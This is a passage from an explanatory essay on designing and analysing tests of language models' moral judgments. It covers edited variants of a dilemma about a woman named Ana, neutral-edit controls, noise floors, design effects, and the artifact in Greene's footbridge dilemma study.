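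The remedy is to express each factor in several ways. For example, an edit can add an excuse by replacing "healthy" with "sick" in a source case where Ana stays home with her healthy child, or remove the excuse by deleting the illness from a source case that already mentions it. The count should also cover content. When 35 of 40 excuses are illnesses, the set tests illness more than excuses in general, much as training on one type of edit taught models little about the others.

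### Length, tone and detail

Source cases and variants can have the same average length even when length predicts the expected verdict. This can happen if, for example, excuses add eight words and aggravating facts remove eight. Lengths therefore have to be compared within pairs, separately for each expected direction of change.

A tester can check for artifacts by scoring a rule that ignores content, such as "the longer text deserves less blame". Suppose the set has 50 excuse variants, 45 of them longer than their source case, and 50 aggravating variants, 40 of them shorter. The rule is right for 85 of the 100, so a model's score of 85% on the same variants would be no evidence of moral judgment. The tester can also score similar rules based on the number of emotional words, the number of people mentioned, and whether the text gives a reason for what Ana did.

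Tone is the hardest of these to balance. A tester can replace "she can't be bothered" with the less blunt "she decides not to go". But a neutral description of a cruel act may leave out part of what makes it cruel, so matching tone exactly can weaken the factor under test.

### Neutral edits as a control

Even a balanced set can mislead if the model reacts to the mere fact that a text has been edited. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) used a design that addresses this problem. The study tested whether programs that write peer reviews become more critical when a paper's reasoning is faulty.

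Dycke and Gurevych started with 133 papers accepted by AI conferences and used a language model to make up to three faulty versions of each. One version overstated a finding, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. Another invented a result that the experiments did not support, and the third changed a real result so that the paper's conclusions no longer followed. They also made neutral versions by switching between active and passive sentences, switching between American and British spelling, adding small language errors, or moving tables and captions. The 391 faulty versions differed from the originals by 579 characters on average, and the 540 neutral versions by 771, so larger edits can't explain a stronger reaction to the faults.

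They compared each new review with the review of the original paper on three measures: how many comments concerned soundness, what share of the comments was positive, and the overall score. None of the 12 automatic reviewers reacted significantly more to the faulty versions than to the neutral ones on any measure. The neutral edits alone changed the reviews a great deal. For the reviewers they examined, only 27% to 57% of the points overlapped between the reviews of the original and the neutrally edited version. Without the neutral versions as a control, a researcher could easily have mistaken such changes for a response to the faults.

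A test may find no difference because it can't detect one. To check for this, Dycke and Gurevych added a simulated reviewer that mentioned every planted fault and lowered its score. They divided the gap between reactions to faulty and neutral versions by the spread of reactions to the neutral ones. The result was 1.70 for the simulated reviewer and 0.13 for the best real one. The test can therefore detect a reviewer that notices every fault, but it might miss one that notices faults in only one paper in ten.

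Some of the planted faults were also debatable. Three researchers checked 92 of the faulty versions and judged that 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but their agreement on this question was only 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One edit lowered a consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807, a change that a competent reviewer might reasonably ignore. Newer models have since replaced the ones the programs used, so the study's design is now more useful than its result.

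For Ana's case, the neutral partner of "Her child falls ill, and she stays home" could be "Her street is quiet, and she stays home", which adds the same number of words in the same place. "It starts to rain, and she stays home" would be a worse choice, because some people might accept rain as a weak excuse. Suppose the tester makes both edits to 100 cases and also submits each source case a second time, with these invented results:

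| Second text | Verdict becomes more lenient | Verdict becomes harsher | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same text again | 4 | 4 | 8% |
| Neutral edit | 6 | 6 | 12% |
| Child falls ill | 26 | 4 | 30% |

The illness flips 18 percentage points more verdicts than a neutral edit of equal size. The direction of the flips is more informative, because neutral edits flip verdicts equally in both directions, while the illness produces a net shift of 22 cases toward leniency. A tester who reported only the 30% flip rate would be counting some flips that any edit would have caused, and a few in the wrong direction.

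### How much disagreement chance produces

Let *p* be the probability that a model says Ana did wrong when it reads the source case. Two independent runs disagree if the first says yes and the second no, or the reverse, so the probability of disagreement is

2*p*(1 − *p*)

A model that gives one of two verdicts with probability *p* = 0.9 will give different verdicts on two independent runs of the same prompt 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18). The same flip rate after a change from Saturday to Sunday would not be evidence that the day affects the verdict.

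The tester needs repeated runs of each case to calculate the noise floor, because the average of *p* over many cases is not enough. A model that condemns the person in every run of 90 cases and in no run of the other 10 also has an average of 0.9, but its verdict on each case never changes.

The noise floor also depends on the comparison. For the same model with *p* = 0.9:

- one run differs from another run 18% of the time;
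- one run differs from the majority of three other runs 12% of the time;
- three runs fail to agree 27% of the time.

A tester who compares each variant with the majority of three source runs should therefore use the 12% as the noise floor. The simplest way to get the right noise floor is to include an exact copy of each source case among its variants and treat it like the rest. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applies the same idea to models that may have changed after further training. His "null test" measures noise by comparing two samples from one unchanged model. In his experiments, most of the noise came from the model under test, not from the AI judge that rated its answers, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

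Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to remove noise unless the tester wants to study the low setting itself. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. At temperature zero, a model that would otherwise condemn Ana 55% of the time in effect always condemns her. An edit that lowers the figure from 55% to 45% then reverses the verdict, while an edit with a much larger effect, from 95% to 60%, leaves it unchanged.

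Miller recommends running each question several times and averaging the results, but the gains shrink quickly. In his example, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second run per question cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, four runs cut it by half, and more runs can never cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from which questions are in the test. When a model answers in one word without reasoning first, the tester can instead use the probability it gives to each verdict, which removes the noise from variation between runs.

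### From flagged pairs to real failures

Cho and colleagues flagged 18% of pairs and found that 62% of the flags they read were real. Multiplying the two gives 0.18 × 0.62 ≈ 11%, but that would be the true failure rate only if they had read a random sample of all flags, which they had not. Suppose 1,000 pairs made from Ana's case and others like it produce 180 flags, 20 from changes of the day and 160 from longer rewrites. The tester reads the same number of each kind, finds that about 90% of the first kind and 34% of the second are real, and averages the two to get 62%. But there are only about 18 + 54 = 72 real failures, so the true rate is about 7%, not 11%.

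If the tester reads a random sample of 100 flags and finds that 62 are real, the share of real flags overall is probably between 52% and 72%, which puts the failure rate between about 9% and 13%. The tester should also read some unflagged pairs, because reading flags can't reveal failures that the test missed. Some of the flags that look real will be chance disagreements, so the tester has to subtract the noise floor as well as remove the bad edits.

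Reading the pairs works best when the reader checks separately whether the edit changed what it was meant to change and whether it left everything else alone. *UNMASK* reports an audit in which a reviewer read 100 machine-made edits that an automatic judge had accepted. The edits were supposed to remove a surface feature without affecting the label. The feature was gone in 98, and the label was unchanged in 94. The remaining errors were subtle, such as a contradiction that had become neutral. The audit covered only five edits per feature, which is enough for an overall estimate but too few to judge any one feature. Even when 45% of the edits for a feature are faulty, a sample of five will contain none of them about 5% of the time.

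### How much information 2,000 variants contain

Ten variants of Ana's promise are not ten independent tests. If a model has an odd view of promises between friends, it will probably show in most of them. Researchers in other fields face the same problem when they study pupils in classes or patients in clinics. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, called the design effect. If each group has *m* members and the correlation within groups is *ρ*, then

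design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

With ten variants per case and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7. A set of 2,000 variants therefore carries about as much information as 540 independent ones (2,000 / 3.7). If the flip rate is 20%, the margin of error is 3.4 percentage points, instead of the 1.8 that a tester would calculate by treating all 2,000 as independent.

The same formula shows where extra effort is worthwhile.

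| Source cases | Variants per case | Total variants | Equivalent number of independent variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 540 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 600 |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 1,080 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Doubling the number of cases doubles the information, while doubling the number of variants per case adds almost none. The tester therefore needs more situations rather than more variants of Ana's promise, even though a language model can easily produce those variants.

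The correlation of 0.3 is a plausible assumption. Miller found that on a test with the same mathematics questions in ten languages, the correct margin of error was 1.88 times the naive one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct margin was three times the naive one.

The tester's own procedure can also create correlation. Suppose the tester compares all ten variants with a single run of the source case, and *p* is 0.9 for every text. The source run gives the unusual verdict one time in ten, and then about nine of the ten variants seem to have flipped. This alone produces a correlation of 0.39. Using the majority verdict from three source runs reduces it to 0.16.

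Two methods are common for analyzing grouped data. One estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole source cases at random, with all their variants, instead of single variants. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does this and also treats repeated runs of the same text as a group. Kaplan draws whole questions because the six wordings of each question in his main tests are not independent. The other method is a mixed model, a regression that gives each source case its own baseline. Dycke and Gurevych used one with a baseline for each paper. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to several language models at once, which helps because comparing six models in pairs takes 15 tests, and some may look significant by chance.

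### The dilemmas behind a well-known result

A few items produced the effect reported in a 2001 moral psychology study by Joshua Greene and colleagues. The study examined how people judge "personal" harms, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five others. People who approved of such harms took longer to answer than people who disapproved. The researchers took this as evidence that approval requires deliberate reasoning, while disapproval comes from a quick emotional reaction.

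McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009), in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, reexamined the data and found that a small number of the dilemmas produced the effect. The harm in those dilemmas had no good justification, so nearly everyone quickly disapproved. Kahane and Shackel (2010), in *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*, give an example from Greene's set in which a young architect considers pushing an unpleasant boss off a building. This is hardly a dilemma, because killing him would serve no greater good.

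An invented example shows how such items can create a difference that exists in no single dilemma. Suppose 100 people judge 15 real dilemmas. Half approve and half disapprove each time, and every answer takes six seconds. They also judge five cases like the architect's, where everyone disapproves within three seconds. The average approval takes six seconds. The average disapproval takes

(750 × 6 + 500 × 3) / 1,250 = 4.8 seconds

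and approval appears to be slower.

Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, accepted that the effect was an artifact and called the reanalysis "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work". He kept the theory, citing later evidence that avoided the problem, including an experiment in which a distracting task slowed approval but not disapproval. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that this research still infers how people reasoned from which option they chose, without testing whether that inference is sound.

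The same thing can happen with Ana's case and the 199 others. If the sick child lowers blame by an average of 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, the model may have become slightly more lenient in every case, or it may have lowered its rating from 10 to 0 in eight cases and not changed it in the rest. The tester should calculate the shift for each source case and read the cases with the largest ones. These cases shouldn't be deleted just because their shifts are large, since that would make any effect look smaller. A case should be dropped only because of its content, and ideally someone who hasn't seen the results should decide.

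Kahane and Shackel had five moral philosophers classify Greene's dilemmas by content in this way. The research required dilemmas that set good consequences against a duty, but only 45% of the impersonal dilemmas and 48% of the personal ones did. Removing unsuitable dilemmas does not always overturn a result, however. Another group, which had used the same dilemmas to study patients with brain damage, repeated its analysis with only the suitable ones and still found that the patients approved of harm for the greater good unusually often.

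### Which edits count as neutral

These checks can show that a set measures something other than reactions to stray words and chance, but they can't show that the expected verdicts are right. If the tester reversed every expected verdict, so that a sick child was supposed to make Ana more blameworthy, nearly all the checks would give the same results. The edited words would predict the verdicts just as well, the lengths would differ by just as much, and the noise floor and the correlation within cases would not change.

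The choice of neutral edits has a similar limit. If a tester changes Ana's friend to her sister, someone who thinks people owe more to their families will expect more blame, while a strict impartialist will treat the edit as neutral. If sister edits flip 25% of verdicts and other neutral edits flip 10%, a control set with equal numbers of each has a flip rate of 17.5%. If adding an illness flips 30% of verdicts, that exceeds the control rate by 12.5 points, compared with 20 points when the sister edits are left out. The model's answers are the same in both analyses, and the results differ only because the testers disagree about whether family ties matter morally.

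Asking several people to classify the edits independently helps somewhat. Kahane and Shackel's philosophers usually agreed, but they were asked which kinds of consideration could support each choice, not how much those considerations should count. They also had to rely on ordinary intuitions instead of sophisticated theories, and Kahane and Shackel admit that how to do this well in general remains an open question. Greene's team had faced a similar problem when it divided its dilemmas into personal and impersonal ones. "We did not know which features were the relevant ones", Greene wrote, so they guessed. Further experiments can settle which features influence people's judgments, which is all the team was trying to find out, but not which features ought to. A tester can at least publish the flip rate for each kind of edit separately, so that someone who thinks family ties matter can move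 the sister edits out of the control group and recalculate.
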